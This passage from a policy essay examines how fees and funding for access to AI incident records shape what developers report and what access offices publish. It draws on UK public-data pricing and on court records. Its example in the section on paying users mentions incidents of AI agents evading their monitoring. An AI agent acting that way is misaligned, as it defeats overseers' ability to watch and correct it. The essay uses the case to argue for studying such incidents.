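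Refunds that arrive years later also miss some of the people who lost most. Someone who decided not to read a case in 2012 because of the price has no payment to refund. Refunds go to those who paid, including large law firms. One objector complained that the firms' clients had probably already reimbursed them, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia replied that the firms' claims were as valid as anyone else's.

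### Repaying whatever the holder spends

Suppose a developer can prepare an incident file for $30,000 using software and a few days of review, or for $90,000 if its lawyers read every line. If the requester pays the bill, the developer has no financial reason to choose the cheaper method. If the rules also allow a 10 percent margin, the developer earns $3,000 with the cheaper method and $9,000 with the other.

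A frontier developer would hardly notice $9,000, but it might welcome the higher price as a way to deter requests. A university team with a budget of $40,000 could afford the first file but not the second. If the developer quotes $90,000, the team drops its request, and the developer has neither refused access nor spent anything. A developer can do this whenever its own estimate sets the price and the requester has to pay it.

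The Office of Fair Trading (OFT) thought that public bodies could become too expensive if nobody controlled their spending, and found that few had targets for reducing costs. Of ten accredited bodies in one part of its survey, only five tried to divide their overheads among their products. Ordnance Survey earned about a quarter of all public-sector income from information but had no system for doing this. Without knowing how costs were divided, the OFT could not tell whether prices were too high. When the courts service for England and Wales did allocate its costs properly, it found that it had been charging too little and raised its prices.

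A holder can also exclude people by what it requires before quoting a price. OFT describes a start-up that needed detailed maps. Ordnance Survey wanted a business plan showing that the licence would earn a certain income, but the start-up couldn't write a credible plan without knowing the licence fee. The start-up was anonymous, so Ordnance Survey had no chance to answer this complaint. A research team would face the same problem if a developer required proof of a grant before quoting a price, since the funder would want to know the price before awarding the grant.

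The complainants in the British study were businesses that wanted to sell products, and some competed with the public body that held the data. The study doesn't show any public body using its prices against a critic. A developer has a different reason to exclude people, but it could use the same methods.

The best protection is to separate what the requester pays from what the developer receives. Every requester could pay a published price of $20,000, while a pooled fund repaid the developer by a formula. Suppose the target cost is $30,000 a file, and the fund and the developer split any overspending or saving equally. A developer that spent $90,000 would lose $30,000, and one that spent $20,000 would gain $5,000. More importantly, an inflated cost estimate would no longer keep requesters out. But the formula would also reward developers for saving money through careless work, so someone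 would have to check each file before the fund paid for it.

### Paying users and the choice of incidents

An access office can't prepare every record, so it has to choose. Suppose the invented office has $380,000 left, enough to prepare ten more incidents at $38,000 each. Ten cases of customer-service chatbots making false promises would attract eight projects from insurers, while ten cases of agents evading their monitoring would attract two from universities. If each project brings in $30,000 above its marginal cost, the chatbot cases earn $240,000 and the monitoring cases only $60,000. An office that relies on fees will prepare the chatbot cases, even if the public would learn far more from the monitoring cases.

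The shared database that Trout and colleagues propose for insurers could have a gap of this kind. They want insurers to use a standard classification of incidents and to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling major claims. This would probably produce better records than many companies keep now. But they advise insurers to exclude some losses that are currently uninsurable, such as those from a failure at the company that supplied the underlying AI model. Insurers would not settle claims for excluded losses, so there would probably be no forensic reports on them. According to the proposal, three suppliers account for over 80 percent of deployments, so the database could miss the failures that affect the most customers at once. Trout and colleagues would partly fill the gap with separate research into such failures and an anonymous reporting system at a US government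 standards agency.

Regular customers can influence the terms of access as well as the choice of records. Britain's Hydrographic Office licensed some electronic sea charts for at least 12 months, even to a ship that would visit an area only once. It told the Office of Fair Trading that shorter licences would benefit some users at the expense of others and would be relatively costly for regular users. If an access office sold only yearly subscriptions, a journalist who needed one incident log for a week would have to pay for the whole year.

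To prevent this, an office can let paying users add incidents to its collection but not replace any. It could choose the year's 100 incidents by a published rule, such as taking the most serious cases and a random sample of near misses. An insurer that wanted another case could pay the $38,000 to prepare it, and every approved team could then access the record.

### Why developers stay silent when reporting is free

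Ordnance Survey and the American courts earned large sums from their records, but a frontier developer would not. Even if the invented office charged its most profitable price and gave the developer the whole $2.45 million surplus, that would be about 0.005 percent of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion a year. The British and American cases are therefore a better guide to how an access office funded by fees would behave than to how a developer would. Developers withhold records mainly to avoid lawsuits and to protect their secrets and reputations.

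McGregor thinks the legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the result. He notes that many companies collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as a harm. A law that covered only documents labelled as incidents would not apply to them. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase their liability. This could make products safer, but it might leave outsiders with little information about the incidents.

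Suppose reporting a serious incident adds $500,000 to a developer's expected legal costs. With the same 2 percent chance of discovery and $1 million penalty as before, reporting costs $480,000 more than silence even if the regulator charges nothing. Reporting would become worthwhile only if the chance of discovery reached 50 percent, or 53 percent with a $30,000 charge. Removing the charge makes little difference here. It matters much more for a near miss that gives nobody grounds to sue, because the charge may then be the largest cost of reporting.

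Legal protection could do more for serious incidents. A law might stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but still let them obtain the underlying logs. Victims would keep most of their evidence, and engineers could write more candidly about the cause.

### When access earns the holder nothing

Abolishing fees creates the opposite risk. A holder that earns nothing from access may supply data late, incomplete or in an unusable form, because supplying it properly costs money.

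The OFT commissioned the consultancy DotEcon to estimate how much value Britain was losing each year through poor supply of public information. It attributed £20 million to high prices, £140 million to restricted competition and £360 million to failure to exploit the information at all. More than two-thirds of this estimated loss, the £360 million, came from a group of bodies, only about 7 percent of which earned anything from their data.

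However, DotEcon did not measure the £360 million attributed to neglect. It assumed that the share of bodies earning income could rise from 7 to 25 percent, and that each new seller would create as much value as the existing ones. The 25 percent came from an earlier comparison between Europe and the United States. But US federal agencies generally had to release their information on a non-commercial basis, so the comparison suggests that a country can get great value from public data without paying the holders to sell it.

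Complaints about service don't clearly show whether cost recovery makes it better or worse. The Environment Agency, whose sales covered only a small part of the cost of its information work, was among the bodies that lacked the staff or software to find all the information they held. But businesses also complained of delays at Ordnance Survey and the Met Office, which had to earn a return from their charges. Of the businesses surveyed, 18 percent reported problems with the supply of data, and about half of those problems were delays.

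An AI developer that must provide incident files without payment could save money by doing the minimum. Suppose a law requires 100 files a year. Preparing a file with timestamps, the model version and an index costs $10,000, while an unsorted copy of the raw logs costs $500. Handing over the raw logs saves the developer $950,000 a year and may still satisfy the law. A pooled fund could remove this incentive by paying the developer $10,000 for each file after an outside reviewer confirmed that it was complete and usable. If the fund paid more than the file cost to prepare, the developer would have a reason to split one incident into several.

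The Met Office's pricing suggests a cheaper safeguard. It charged competing forecasters the same price for weather observations as it charged its own forecasting business, and OFT held this up as good practice. An AI law could similarly entitle outside readers to the same version of a log, and the same search tools, that the developer's investigators use. Developers need good data for their own investigations, so outsiders would benefit from work the developer had already done. The rule would not help with an incident that the developer never investigated.

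### A test for any scheme

Anyone designing a scheme should ask who would earn more or spend less if developers reported less or the access office published less, and what rule stops those people from acting on that incentive.

New York's levy could discourage reporting, depending on how the state divides the cost among developers, which the law leaves open. If the state charges by the number of reports, every developer will save money by not reporting incidents. Charging by revenue would avoid this because a developer's bill would stay the same however many incidents it reported. The AI Incident Database's sponsors, who get early access to its data, could gain if everyone else had to wait longer. A fixed limit on the time between finishing an entry and publishing it would prevent longer delays.

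The rule also needs someone to enforce it. Just over eight years after the British study, DotEcon's *Independent evaluation of the OFT's 2006 market study* (2015) found that the government had not fully implemented the study's most important recommendations. Treasury guidance still let the bodies with the largest information businesses divide their fixed costs among products as they chose. The field's regulator could not compel them to follow its recommendations, and its resources had hardly changed since 2006, when it had £700,000 for the task. DotEcon had worked on the original study and may have favoured its advice, but the regulator's lack of power was a matter of record. A rule on safety data should count in this test only if someone independent of the scheme can inspect its accounts and order it to change.
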